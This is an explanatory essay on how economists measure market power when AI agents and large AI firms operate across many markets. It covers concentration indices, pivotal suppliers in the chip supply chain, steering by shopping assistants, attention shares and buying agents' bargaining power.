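The imaginary seller of household goods has so far used its AI agent only in the kettle market. An agent that can set prices, order stock and invest in one market can probably do the same in others at little extra cost. Suppose it enters 200 markets of equal size that together make up the whole economy. Each market has ten firms of equal size, and the agent wins 5% of each market.

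Suppose an economy has 200 markets of equal size, each split evenly among ten firms, and an AI agent takes 5% of every market. The agent then controls 5% of everything the economy sells, but the HHI in each market falls from 1,000 to about 928. The agent's share adds 25 points (5²), which is less than the index loses as the ten older firms shrink from 10% to 9.5% each. A firm that monopolised one of the markets would control only 0.5% of total output, yet it would raise that market's HHI to 10,000 and the average across all 200 markets by 45 points.

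### The share of the largest firms

Aggregate concentration is the share of a whole economy's assets or sales that its largest firms hold. Calculating it doesn't require deciding where one market ends and the next begins, and it would count the agent's 5% in full.

Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann compiled the longest American series from a century of tax statistics in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2024). Between the early 1930s and the 2010s, the share of all corporate assets held by the largest 1% of corporations rose from about 70% to about 97%, and the share held by the largest 0.1% rose from 47% to 88%. Concentration rose most in industries that invested heavily in research and information technology, which also tended to grow faster. Kwon and his co-authors therefore attribute the trend to growing economies of scale, which fits Demsetz's view that efficient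 firms become large. The series gives little information about any single firm, since the top 0.1% of several million corporations includes thousands of companies.

Figures for AI companies come from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks. Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*, calculated what share of several economies the 20 largest listed AI firms account for:

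| Economy | Stock-market value, end of 2025 | Capital spending, 2024 | Revenue, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30–40% | 21% | 11% |
| South Korea | 30–40% | 26% | 12% |
| Netherlands | 30–40% | 4% | 4% |
| Taiwan | 30–40% | not available | not available |
| China | about 10% | 1% | 2% |

The totals for spending and revenue cover only listed companies outside finance, so the firms' share of all business is smaller. The figures also cover each company's entire business, including Apple's phones and Meta's advertising. Because Frost and colleagues chose firms that are giants today, their sample favors firms that grew, which may explain some of the increase they report over time.

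Revenue is also different from output. If a chipmaker sells a chip for $100, a cloud company uses it to sell $150 of computing, and a laboratory uses that computing to sell $200 of AI services, their revenues total $450. But they have added only $200 to the economy's output, assuming the chipmaker bought nothing from anyone else. Frost and colleagues do compare AI-related investment with GDP, putting it at about 4.9% of American GDP in 2025. But that figure includes investment by other companies, and it measures what firms spent on AI rather than the giants' output.

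Of the three columns, revenue measures what the firms sell now, and capital spending reflects what they are building. In the United States, the firms' share of capital spending is almost twice their share of revenue, so they are likely to grow relative to other firms if the investment pays off. Stock-market value reflects profits that investors expect many years ahead, so it gives the earliest but least reliable warning. The Dutch row contains only ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML would look minor by revenue, but investors value it as if it were close to indispensable.

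### Meeting the same rivals everywhere

An agent active in 200 markets will meet the same competitors in many of them. In 1990 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston worked out when this contact helps firms keep prices high.

Suppose two sellers meet in kettles and in toasters, and each market yields a total of $10 million a year as long as both keep the price high. Seller A has 80% of kettles and 20% of toasters, and seller B has the reverse. Whoever undercuts the other takes the whole $10 million for one year, after which a price war wipes out profits for good. Let δ be the value today of a dollar that arrives in a year. If A considers toasters alone, cooperating is worth $2 million a year, so it cooperates only if

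2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 10, or δ ≥ 0.8

If undercutting in one market starts a price war in both, A would do best to undercut in both at once. It would gain $20 million immediately and give up $10 million a year:

10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 20, or δ ≥ 0.5

Contact in two markets therefore lets less patient sellers keep prices high. But if each seller had half of each market, the threshold would be 0.5 whether they met in one market or both. Bernheim and Whinston proved that contact across markets makes no difference when the firms and markets are identical and unit costs don't depend on scale. There is some evidence for the effect in practice, as William Evans and Ioannis Kessides found in 1994 that American air fares were higher on routes where the competing airlines also met on many other routes.

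AI agents may depend less than airlines do on multimarket contact to sustain cooperation. If an agent detects and answers a price cut within a minute, the cheater profits for a minute instead of a year. The relevant δ is then almost 1, and cooperating is more profitable than cheating even for a firm with 20% of one market. Multimarket contact probably matters more for decisions that rivals see late or can't answer quickly, such as annual contracts with suppliers. An analyst could measure this contact by counting the markets in which each pair of firms competes, which neither the HHI nor aggregate concentration does.

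### Whether size alone gives leverage

A firm with 5% of each of 200 markets may still face strong competition in all of them. If its agent charges $5 too much for a kettle, the customer buys from someone else. If the agent refuses to deal with a particular household in every market, the household can still buy from the suppliers that hold the other 95%. Dahl's measure of power, the change in what other people do because of the agent, is then close to zero. On this view, aggregate concentration would give false alarms if used to measure power, because it measures only size.

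The objection is right about ordinary trade, but a large firm can also lose money for longer than its rivals. Suppose each of the 200 markets has annual sales of $1 billion and the agent's firm has 5% of each. It then sells $10 billion a year, and at a 2% margin its profit is $200 million. It cost the household-goods seller $24 million to close most of its rivals by pricing below cost. That is 12% of the large firm's annual profit, but a firm with 5% of one market and the same margin would need 24 years of profit to pay for it. Lenders might finance the smaller firm if the plan were sound, which reduces the advantage of size without removing it.

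A large firm can also affect people it has no power to command. If the American AI giants halved their capital spending, total spending by listed companies outside finance would fall by about a tenth, and builders and equipment makers would lay people off. The Next Web (2026) reports a BIS warning that disappointing returns could cause such a pullback. But no firm would be using that pullback to obtain anything. To gain leverage, a firm would have to threaten to cut its spending unless someone complied, and the threat would be credible only if carrying it out did not hurt the firm more than backing down.

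The objection is therefore stronger against using size to measure present power than against using it to forecast future power. A firm can use large profits to buy political influence or market power in a particular market, and a firm active in 200 markets has many to choose from. Its cheapest option may be to buy a small company whose product every other firm needs.

### Concentration from cloud to gallium

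An AI model runs on chips in a data centre, and making those chips takes a long chain of specialised steps. Akimitsu calculated an HHI for many of these steps, and most are far above the 1,149 that he found for the use of models:

| Step | Largest share | HHI | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | top three: 63% | 1,410 | revenue, used in place of computing capacity |
| Chip-design software | top three: 74% | 2,030 | estimate by a market-research firm |
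| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% | 4,174 | estimate by a market-research firm |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC: 90% | 8,100 | estimate by a market-research firm |
| Gallium production | China: 99% | 9,804 | official US statistics |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML: 100% | about 10,000 | a single manufacturer |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory beside an AI chip, and packaging joins the two into a working unit. Extreme-ultraviolet lithography prints the finest circuits. Gallium is a metal that some chips require.

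These figures vary widely in precision. The memory index corresponds to three suppliers with shares of 57%, 22% and 21%. The packaging index is 90², or 8,100, and would be 8,200 if one other company had the remaining 10%. The packaging market is labelled CoWoS, TSMC's name for its own technology, so including rival methods might lower TSMC's share. The cloud figure is a lower bound, and Akimitsu does not give the three shares behind it. Even if firms with 5% each held the other 37%, the index would only reach about 1,590.

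A 2025 OECD background note on competition in AI infrastructure supports Akimitsu's ranking, though the two draw on some of the same studies. It reports that a single firm has over 80% of the segment in each of advanced lithography, advanced AI-chip fabrication and graphics processors for AI. Three firms together have over 60% in each of high-bandwidth memory, cloud and design software. The OECD did not test whether these segments are markets in the economic sense. It also says that less public information is available on shares in packaging, so the packaging figure of 8,100 deserves less confidence than the figures for memory and lithography.

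Market-share estimates for AI chips still leave much room for error. Akimitsu puts the leading firm's share of AI accelerators at 86%, while Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, quote a Wells Fargo estimate that Nvidia had 98% of graphics processors in data centres. Squaring these shares gives about 7,400 and 9,600. For China, the OECD cites 2025 estimates of 54% for Nvidia and 28% for Huawei.

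The gallium figure treats China as one supplier, although the metal comes from producers within it. This is reasonable because the Chinese government decides who may export. It required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024. An index of company shares would have attributed the government's power to the producers.

### Cheap inputs that nobody can replace

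A high price for an input may hardly affect the final product. Akimitsu uses a standard result from the theory of costs:

% rise in the product's cost = input's share of that cost × % rise in the input's price

The formula holds exactly for small changes. Suppose a hypothetical chip costs $10,000 to make and contains $1 of gallium. If the price of gallium rose tenfold, the chip would cost $10,009, an increase of 0.09%. But if the supplier refused to sell gallium at any price, the chip could not be made. The threat comes from losing the input, and margins on the finished product can't be used to detect it in advance.

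The gallium supplier's own Lerner index might not reveal its power either. If the gallium costs 50 cents to produce and sells for $1, the index is 0.50, the same as for the village shop's torches. A chipmaker would pay much more than $1 rather than stop production, so something must be keeping the price down, most likely the risk that a high price would bring in competitors. Gallium is a by-product of refining bauxite and zinc ores, and Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing material could yield five times current production. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped producing it when cheaper Chinese gallium appeared.

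By keeping its price low, a dominant supplier can keep potential rivals out of business and its customers dependent. The low markup that gives a supplier a low Lerner index can therefore help it preserve its power to refuse to sell. The price of gallium outside China rose sharply after China restricted exports, but by then China had already used its power.

Ranking suppliers by margin can also put them in the wrong order. ASML reported a gross margin of about 51% for 2024, well below Nvidia's 75%, although Nvidia has competitors and ASML has none for its most advanced machines. Gross margin is an imperfect substitute for the Lerner index, and ASML may charge less than it could because a handful of chipmakers buy most of its machines. Even so, a ranking by margin would put Nvidia's power well above ASML's, although ASML's machines are needed to make Nvidia's chips.

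### Can the market manage without this supplier?

Electricity regulators have long faced a similar problem. Because storing electricity is expensive, supply has to match demand at every moment, and a generator with a small share can become indispensable on a hot afternoon. They call a supplier pivotal if the others together could not meet demand without it. The residual supply index expresses this as a number:

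residual supply index = (total capacity − this supplier's capacity) / demand

A supplier is pivotal when its index is below 1. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission uses a version of this test when deciding whether a company may sell electricity at market prices.

Suppose ten companies can each generate 1,000 megawatts, so any nine of them can supply 9,000. At night, demand is 7,000 megawatts. Each company's residual supply index is 9,000/7,000, or 1.29, and the other nine can meet demand without it. On a hot afternoon, demand reaches 9,500 megawatts. The index falls to 0.95, and each company can set its own price for the last 500 megawatts. The HHI based on capacity is 1,000 at both times.

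The test also works for the parcel company that all ten sellers of household goods depend on. Suppose each seller ships 4 million baskets a year, for a total of 40 million. The parcel company can carry 25 million of them, and two smaller carriers can carry 10 million each. The parcel company's residual supply index is 20/40, or 0.5. Delivery accounts for $4 of the $100 price of a basket, so a 10% increase in the delivery price would add only 40 cents.

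Now the seller's agent buys the parcel company and stops carrying its rivals' goods. The nine rivals need to ship 36 million baskets, but the two other carriers can take only 20 million. If the agent can find the stock to serve the customers its rivals can no longer reach, its seller's market share rises from 10% to 50% and the HHI from 1,000 to about 2,780. But on the day of the purchase, the seller's share, the HHI for household goods and the price of a basket had not changed. The residual supply index, combined with a check of who owned the carriers, would have shown the danger that day.

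Chip supply looks much tighter than parcel delivery. If the three memory makers' capacity is proportional to their shares and every factory is full, the largest has an index of 0.43 and the two smaller ones about 0.78. All three are pivotal, including the one with 21% of sales. If demand fell to three quarters of capacity, only the largest would still be pivotal. The same company can therefore gain or lose this kind of power within a year even if its market share and the HHI stay the same.

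The result depends on how long customers can wait. Two carriers can buy vans within a few months, while a new mine usually takes a decade or more to go from discovery to production. Stocks also protect customers. A chipmaker with a year's supply of gallium can keep producing through a short embargo, and lithography machines already in a factory keep working if ASML stops selling new ones, at least until they need parts or repairs. An analyst should therefore calculate the index for several periods, such as a month, a year and five years, and count stocks as capacity.

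A pivotal supplier also isn't necessarily willing to refuse a sale. ASML earns nothing from a machine it doesn't sell, and it depends on a few large customers as much as they depend on it. Refusing makes the most sense for an owner that could gain elsewhere, such as a government in a trade dispute or a seller that wants its rivals' customers.

Several firms in a supply chain can be pivotal at once. ASML could stop the production of new advanced chips in the long run, TSMC could stop it this month, and neither needs the other's consent. If each is counted as controlling nearly all of the output, their shares add up to far more than 100%. Power over an essential input is more like a veto than a market share, so adding it to a firm's percentage of sales would make little sense.

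### Suppliers that own their customers

One company can hold several of these positions. Frost and colleagues divide the AI supply chain into five layers: chips, data centres, data, models and applications. The large American AI firms were active in two of these layers on average in the early 2000s and are now active in three or four.

Korinek and Vipra explain why this expansion is profitable. Training is a fixed cost, so the cost per use falls as the number of users grows, which is an economy of scale. There are also economies of scope, because the same model can correct a letter, check computer code and plan a holiday. A developer that has paid for training once can enter many markets, as the imaginary agent entered 200.

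Korinek and Vipra also cite an estimate that spending on computing for the most advanced models has roughly tripled every year. If developers together earn $8 billion a year above their running costs and each needs $1 billion to train a competitive model, the market can support eight developers. If the cost of training then triples and the money available only doubles, it can support five. In November 2024 they could not say whether training costs or the money available would grow faster. They noted that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, so a newcomer with enough money could still enter the market.

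Combining two layers can lower prices even as it concentrates control. Suppose one cloud company is the only source of computing and one laboratory is the only developer of a service. Each unit of the service requires computing that costs the cloud company $20 to provide, and there are no other costs. At a price of *P* dollars, customers buy 100 − *P* units. The cloud company's most profitable price is $60 a unit, and the laboratory then charges customers $80, because each company adds its own margin and ignores the sales that the other loses. If they merge, the most profitable price for customers falls by a quarter to $60, and the Lerner index for the whole chain falls from 0.75 to 0.67. But the merged company can now refuse to sell computing to any new laboratory that might compete with its own.

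That refusal is an example of foreclosure, which means denying rivals an input or a route to customers. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* lists both efficiencies and foreclosure among the likely results of links between layers. The efficiencies would show up in prices at once, but the foreclosure would show up only later, if rivals failed to appear.

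A company can get some of the same control without a merger. *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes how the largest cloud companies may sell computing to AI developers, distribute their models and invest in them. By late 2024 Microsoft had provided OpenAI with close to $14 billion in funding and become its exclusive cloud provider, while also developing competing models. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use this position to strangle OpenAI. Alphabet and Amazon had invested in Anthropic, and Amazon's cloud business was Anthropic's primary training partner.

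Hindustan Times' *The interlinked AI business empire and its economics* summarises a later BIS bulletin that measured financial and trading ties between AI firms from 2021 to 2025. Other AI firms provided 55.2% of the money invested in AI firms. Deals between AI firms that also bought from or sold to each other made up about 16% of all deals but 46.4% of the total value. These ties can be sensible, since a supplier often knows better than a bank whether its customer can pay.

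Suppliers' investments in their own customers also distort the other measures. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a laboratory that spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker's revenue rises by $10 billion without any new money from outside customers. Both firms may then rise in value on the stock market or in private funding rounds. Aggregate concentration based on sales or market value would increase, but how much lasting power anyone had gained would depend on whether the laboratory eventually found paying users. According to The Next Web, the BIS says that companies usually disclose little about the terms of such deals.

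The modified HHI covers only shareholdings that link competitors. It could count Alphabet's stake in Anthropic, whose Claude competes with Alphabet's Gemini, but not Nvidia's stake in a laboratory that buys its chips. The pivotal-supplier test, applied to one customer at a time, is more useful for links between suppliers and customers. If a laboratory needs 100 units of computing and its other suppliers could provide only 40, its main cloud provider has great leverage over it, whether or not the provider owns shares in it. OpenAI's $300 billion computing deal with Oracle in 2025 probably reduced Microsoft's leverage over OpenAI, even if Microsoft's shareholding stayed the same.

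## Power exercised without raising a price

A cloud company that can cut off a laboratory has power over it before any price changes. A company that controls an AI agent can also use its power without raising prices. It can let a free service get worse, send shoppers to one seller instead of another, influence what people read, or pay workers and suppliers less. Lerner designed his index for sellers that overcharge customers, so it measures all of these uses of power poorly.

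### Free products

Suppose an AI assistant costs its developer $1 a month per user to run, and users pay nothing. The Lerner index is undefined at a price of zero, and at one cent a month it would be −99. But if advertisers pay the developer $3 a month for each user, counting that money as the price gives an index of 0.67.

That figure is closer to the truth, but it doesn't show whether the margin comes at the expense of advertisers or of users, who may put up with more advertising or worse answers. OpenAI began testing advertising in ChatGPT in the United States in January 2026, according to the marketing trade publication PPC Land. Perplexity, a smaller rival, dropped its own tests because it feared losing users' trust, and Anthropic announced that it would keep Claude free of advertising. If users dislike advertising enough to switch to Claude, OpenAI has little power over them, whatever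 its margin.

Economists can adapt the hypothetical monopolist test to free products by asking about a small but lasting fall in quality instead of a price rise. Suppose one company owned every free assistant and, as above, kept $2 per user a month. Moving everyone to a weaker model could save it 10 cents per user, so it would keep $2.10. The change would raise its profit as long as it lost fewer than 0.10/2.10, or about 4.8%, of its users. If only 3% would leave for search engines or paid assistants, free assistants are a market of their own.

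In 2014 China's Supreme People's Court ruled on a dispute between two software companies, Qihoo 360 and Tencent, over Tencent's free messaging service QQ. The court thought a test based on a price rise was poorly suited to free products. It considered a test based on a fall in quality, but thought such a fall was hard to quantify. It relied on a qualitative assessment and ruled for Tencent, although QQ had more than 80% of the market.

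A fall in quality is hard to measure partly because its size depends on the unit chosen. If an assistant answers 95% of factual questions correctly, a 5% fall in accuracy takes it to about 90% and nearly doubles the number of wrong answers. A 5% rise in errors takes the error rate from 5% to only 5.25%, which hardly anyone would notice. Quality also has many parts. The Autorité de la concurrence considers answer quality an important part of competition between AI agents, and says it depends on the features around a model as well as the model itself. An update might make an assistant better at programming and worse at recipes, so whether quality has fallen depends on the user.

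Users may also fail to notice that answers have become worse. Few would then leave, and the test would indicate a narrow market even if good alternatives were easy to switch to. An investigator could separate ignorance from a lack of alternatives by telling some users about the change and comparing the share of them who leave with the share of other users who do.

The best practical substitute for measuring a markup is probably to ask the assistant the same several hundred questions every month and have experts grade the answers without knowing when they were given. The investigator would also record waiting times and the number of advertisements. If quality falls for a year and informed users stay, the developer probably has power over them, unless its costs have risen. PPC Land cites an estimate by the consultancy EY that a complex task with several steps cost an AI agent's operator $1.20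 on average in 2026, while a single answer cost 4 cents in 2023. A developer that limits free use may only be trying to cover such costs.

### Choosing which sellers a shopper sees

Suppose one assistant handles 60% of all purchases of household goods and divides them equally among the ten sellers, each of which has 10% of the market. The HHI is 1,000. The assistant then stops recommending one seller, and its users follow the advice. That seller loses 60% of its sales, so its market share drops to 4%. The other nine rise to about 10.7% each, and the HHI rises to 1,040. An authority would hardly notice the change, and the Lerner index of all ten sellers could stay at 0.40. The HHI measures how purchases are divided among sellers, so it doesn't capture the power of an assistant that sells no household goods.

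The Autorité de la concurrence ran an experiment in May 2026 to see where assistants get their shopping advice. It put 350 questions from imaginary French shoppers to ChatGPT and Gemini: 100 each about electronics, household appliances and transport, and 50 about hotels. For the 200 questions on electronics and appliances, it followed up by asking for offers with prices from French retailers. A language model wrote the questions, and staff checked them. Both assistants had to search the web, and the authority recorded the sites they used.

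| | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Most consulted site, first questions | Reddit (306 of 350) | YouTube (68 of 350) |
| Most consulted site, follow-up questions | Reddit (171 of 200) | Idealo (174 of 200) |
| Different sites used for 100 transport questions | 42 | 112 |
| Different sites used for 50 hotel questions | 152 | 276 |

ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit for most first questions but cited it in only two of its answers to them. The opinion gives Reddit's share of ChatGPT's follow-up questions as 49%, apparently because it divides 171 by 350 instead of 200. The correct figure would be about 86%. Gemini relied on price-comparison sites such as Idealo for its follow-up answers. Two shoppers asking the same question could therefore get advice from very different sources, depending on which assistant they used.

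Both assistants spread their consultations across many sites. The ten sites ChatGPT consulted most accounted for 24% of its consultations. Even if one site had almost all of that 24%, the HHI across all the sites ChatGPT consulted would be below 600, although the assistant alone chose them all.

The authority warns that the results are not statistically significant and that the assistants may behave differently in their consumer apps. The experiment also recorded the sites the assistants consulted, not purchases, so it cannot show that either company steered shoppers for its own benefit. Google owns YouTube, for example, but Gemini may have consulted it often simply because the site has many product reviews.

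For now, steering can affect only a small part of French online shopping. Less than 5% of the traffic to retailers' sites comes directly from AI agents, though the authority says this could approach 25% by 2030. Agents typically show only a few options, while the first page of search results lists about ten, so a small seller that an agent leaves out may become almost invisible. A large seller has more ways to resist. Amazon has blocked the agents of Google, OpenAI and others from its shop, and it can do without them because many shoppers come to it directly.

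### When one model makes every choice

*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market in which language models chose the trucking firms. Each day for 30 days, 50 companies with goods to transport chose from 20 firms. Each company's agent received every firm's price, customer rating, size and speciality, and ranked its top three. If the first was full, the load went to the second, then the third. Firms that turned work away raised their prices.

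On the first day, the agents mostly chose the same few firms. When GPT made all the decisions and saw all 20 firms, the three most popular firms received 79% of first choices on average. Claude and Gemini had the same favourite as GPT when they chose from the same set of firms. But the favourite soon filled up and became expensive, and the top-three share fell to about 42% over the month, compared with the 18% that random choice would have given.

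The GPT agents had as much control at the end of the month as at the start, although the concentration of the firms they chose had roughly halved. Showing the agents how much room each truck firm had left reduced the HHI of first choices on the first day from about 3,100 to 1,100, again without changing who made the decisions.

In some runs, Ezaki and colleagues divided the 50 companies almost equally among GPT, Claude and Gemini. If each model counts as one chooser, this split lowers the choosers' HHI to about 3,300, from 10,000 when GPT made every choice. The three largest trucking firms' combined share averaged 41%, compared with 46% in the GPT-only runs, and the difference could be due to chance. Concentration among the chosen firms is therefore a poor guide to how concentrated the choosers are.

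Whoever drew up the list of firms held part of the power. With GPT, the final top-three share stayed between 26% and 31% when each agent saw up to ten randomly selected firms, but reached 43% when each saw all 20. Much of this increase is mechanical, since 50 agents cannot all pick a firm that appears on only a few of their lists. The choice of model also mattered, because with Claude, the top-three share stayed between 25% and 31% whatever the length of the list.

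The simulation probably exaggerates how alike real agents would be, because all 50 had the same instructions except for a stated priority such as cost or reliability. Ezaki and colleagues call the crowding on the first day an upper bound. The crowding is also not a sign of abuse. In one set of firms, the favourite was the cheapest established firm with high reliability, which a sensible human might also have picked.

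Dahl's *M*, the change in what people do because of someone else's action, is a better measure of steering. PPC Land describes a randomised experiment that measured such a change among more than a thousand Chrome users. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, reduced clicks on ordinary links to other sites by 39.8%. A tester could measure steering in shopping by hiding one seller from a random half of an assistant's users and comparing the two halves' purchases. Suppose the assistant handles 60% of the seller's sales. If four fifths of those buyers go elsewhere when it hides the seller, and the other fifth ask for the seller by name, the assistant controls 48% of the seller's sales.

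### Shares of attention

An assistant can also influence people who buy nothing through it, because it selects what they read. The number of users is a poor measure of this influence, since some check its answers elsewhere and others don't. *Media Power* (Prat, 2018) addresses the same problem in newspapers and television. It defines a news organisation's power as its ability to make voters take decisions they would not take if reporting were unbiased.

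He starts with individual people instead of markets. In the simplest version, which an article from the World Economic Forum explains, a person who uses *n* news sources gives each of them 1/*n* of their attention. A source's attention share is the average over the whole population, counting zero for everyone who doesn't use it:

attention share = (sum of 1/*n* over the source's users) / population

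The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* describes an imaginary country of 20 million people. Ten million get all their news from one television channel. Another five million watch a second channel and read a newspaper, and the last five million use four sources, including the second channel. The two channels look equally powerful by ratings, since each has ten million viewers, but the first has an attention share of 50% and the second only 19%. The second channel gets half the attention of five million people and a quarter of the attention of another five million.

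A review of prices can miss this kind of power. When 21st Century Fox tried to buy the broadcaster Sky in 2017, the deal was unlikely to raise prices for consumers, but British reviewers objected because it would have reduced the variety of independent news.

The calculation also works for an AI assistant. Suppose 400 out of 1,000 people ask an assistant for advice on household goods, and another 400 read a review site. Half of the assistant's users consult nothing else, and the other half also consult three other sources. Everyone who reads the review site also uses three other sources. The assistant's attention share is (200 × 1 + 200 × 1/4) / 1,000, or 25%, and the review site's is (400 × 1/4) / 1,000, or 10%.

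Prat turns attention into a limit on influence by assuming the worst case, in which the owner cares only about promoting one side and people believe what they read. An investigator then doesn't have to guess the owner's motives, which would be even harder with an AI system. Assuming that only some people are so trusting lowers the limit. Columbia Business School, reporting on Prat's work with Patrick Kennedy, assumes that a quarter of voters are. A source with 8% of attention could then move 1% of votes from one side to the other, which changes the gap between them by two percentage points. By the same arithmetic, the assistant could move about 3% of purchases if shoppers were choosing between two brands of kettle. That figure is a maximum, and it would be the same for an assistant that gave honest advice.

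Kennedy and Prat (2019) calculated attention shares from surveys that asked people which news sources they follow. This is harder with assistants, because an answer from ChatGPT may draw heavily on Reddit without naming it. Crediting all the attention to the assistant, which decides what to pass on, gives a reasonable upper limit on its share. When an agent reorders detergent for someone, that person may give the purchase no attention. The agent's attention share is then zero even though it made the whole decision, so an investigator would need the steering test instead.

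### Paying workers and suppliers less

Suppose the imaginary seller's agent bargains so hard with suppliers that the marginal cost of a basket falls from $60 to $54. If the price stays at $100, the seller's Lerner index rises from 0.40 to 0.46, as if it had gained power over its customers. If the seller cuts the price to $90, the index stays at 0.40 and doesn't reflect its new power over suppliers.

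Economists measure this kind of power with the markdown, the gap between what a worker or supplier adds to revenue and what the buyer pays them. They often write it as a ratio:

markdown = revenue added by one more worker / wage

A ratio of 1 means that workers receive everything they add to revenue. Suppose the seller employs 100 packers at $20 an hour and must raise the wage by 0.5% to attract one more. Hiring her costs about $30 an hour, because the seller pays her a little over $20 and gives each of the other 100 a 10-cent raise. The seller will hire her only if she adds at least that much to revenue, so the markdown is 30/20, or 1.5. In general, the markdown equals 1 + 1/η, where η is the percentage by which the number of willing workers grows when the wage rises by 1% (2 in this example).

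Chen Yeh, Claudia Macaluso and Brad Hershbein estimated markdowns at American factories in *Monopsony in the US Labor Market* (2022). The average markdown was 1.53, so a worker received about 65 cents of each dollar she added. Their method applies the markup formula to both materials and labour. The formula gives the markup when applied to materials, whose price the firm can't influence, and the markup multiplied by the markdown when applied to labour. If the results are 1.2 for materials and 1.8 for labour, the markdown is 1.8/1.2, or 1.5.

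An AI agent can distort this estimate as easily as it distorts the markup. Suppose wages are 15% of a firm's revenue and the output elasticity of labour is 0.27, which gives the 1.8 above. The firm then replaces a third of its staff with an agent, and wages fall to 10% of revenue. An economist who still used the old elasticity would get 2.7 for labour and a markdown of 2.25, even if no remaining worker had taken a pay cut.

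The ratio could also miss market power. An agent that negotiates with each worker separately could hire the extra packer without giving the other 100 a raise. It would keep hiring until the last worker's pay nearly matched the revenue she added, so her markdown would be close to 1, while it paid the rest only enough to keep them from leaving. A better measure would compare pay with added revenue across the whole workforce, and test how many workers would leave if the agent offered them slightly less.

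### Agents that buy for many customers

A shopper can't negotiate with a large shop over the price of a torch, but an agent that shops for millions of people might. Agranat and Gal (2025), in *Fueling Concentration*, argue that buying agents pool their customers' bargaining power, even when each customer gives different instructions. An agent with more customers gets better terms, which attract more customers and improve its terms again. This is a network effect, because each new customer makes the agent more valuable to the others. Agranat and Gal expect a few very large agents to emerge, perhaps without better technology than their rivals. Agents that sell on behalf of many firms could grow in the same way.

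They add that competition law might not apply to such an agent. An agent that represented 25% of a shop's customers would be well below the usual thresholds for monopoly, but the shop might still give in to its demands.

Size alone doesn't explain why a large agent would get a better discount than a single customer. If the imaginary seller makes $40 on each basket, it loses $40 per basket whether one customer leaves or 250,000 do, so it should be willing to offer either the same discount. But the seller will take the time to negotiate with a large agent, and losing so many customers at once might leave the seller unable to pay its fixed costs.

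The second advantage could be measured with a test like the one for pivotal suppliers. Suppose the seller earns $40 million a year above marginal cost on a million baskets and has fixed costs of $32 million. Without the agent's 25% of customers, it would earn $30 million. Dividing 30 by 32 gives 0.94, and a result below 1 means the seller can't survive for long without the agent. If the agent had 15% of the customers, the result would be 1.06. The test should allow for any customers the seller could win back, since some of the agent's users may prefer the seller to the agent.

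Agranat and Gal also argue that an agent can combine its power across products. In their example, an agent represents 20% of flashlight buyers, 15% of tomato buyers and 10% of mug buyers, which they think gives it far more influence over a shop than these shares suggest. This seems overstated, because if those are also its shares of the shop's own customers, the shop would lose only between 10% and 20% of its combined sales of the three products if the agent left. Combining products does let the agent threaten to take its tomato buyers elsewhere unless the shop discounts mugs, which would help if losing the mug buyers alone would do the shop little harm.

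The predicted growth of a few giant agents is also uncertain, because Agranat and Gal's argument is theoretical and includes no data on actual discounts. If an agent with 20% of shoppers gets 8% off and one with 40% gets 9%, the smaller agent could still compete by giving better advice. Shoppers who use several agents could compare their offers, which would make it easier for a new agent to gain customers.

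### Powerful agents and lower prices

Buying agents may weaken sellers' power. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect these agents to make searching much quicker and easier, and to be harder to sway with advertising or confusing contracts. A shopper who needs 20 minutes to check another website may accept a price several dollars too high, whereas an agent can check ten sellers in seconds. Agents can also bargain for longer than people, because running them longer costs little.

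Suppose each seller now loses 2.5% of its sales when it alone raises its price by 1%. At its most profitable price, its Lerner index is 1/2.5, or 0.40, which corresponds to the usual price of $100. If agents make shoppers more willing to switch sellers and the loss rises to 4%, the index falls to 0.25 and the price to $80. This could happen even while one agent handles most of the purchases.

An agent's mistakes might even help buyers. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model in which agents' choices differ from what their users want in a way that pushes prices down. For example, an agent might switch sellers over a 10-cent difference that its user would have ignored. The user sometimes gets a product she likes less, but sellers have to compete harder, and in the model buyers can come out ahead overall.

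Prices may not fall as far as this suggests. Shahidi and colleagues point out that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely failed to. Better search can also raise prices when products differ. A shopper whose agent finds exactly the kettle she wants is less willing to accept another, so the seller of that kettle can charge more. Sellers might also make their prices harder to compare, or use what an agent reveals about its user to charge that user more.

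Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that shoppers bring with them from those that a shopping platform provides, which they compare to the shoes that bowling alleys lend to customers. A platform's own agent may have better information about the site, but it may also favour products that earn the platform more and leave out offers from other sites.

Even an agent that lowers prices can keep part of the gain. Suppose competition between the ten sellers brings the price of a basket down from $100 to $80, and an agent that most shoppers use then charges sellers a commission of $15 per basket. If the sellers pass all of it on, shoppers pay $95, which is $5 less than the original $100. The sellers' Lerner index, counting the commission as a cost, is only about 0.21. An investigator who looked only at the falling price and the sellers' margins would miss the agent's $15. To detect it, the investigator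 would have to record what the shopper pays, what the seller keeps and what the agent takes, and follow all three as the agent grows.

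## Political influence

An agent that takes a $15 commission from every basket also gives its owner money to spend outside the market. She could pay lobbyists to argue for a rule that keeps out new shopping agents, which would help protect that commission. If market power reliably led to this kind of influence, measures of market power would also give early warning of political power.

### Means and motive

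Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in 2017 that market power and political power can reinforce each other. He called this the Medici vicious circle, after the dynasty that controlled the Florentine Republic. In Akimitsu's summary, market power gives a firm both the means and the motive to acquire political power.

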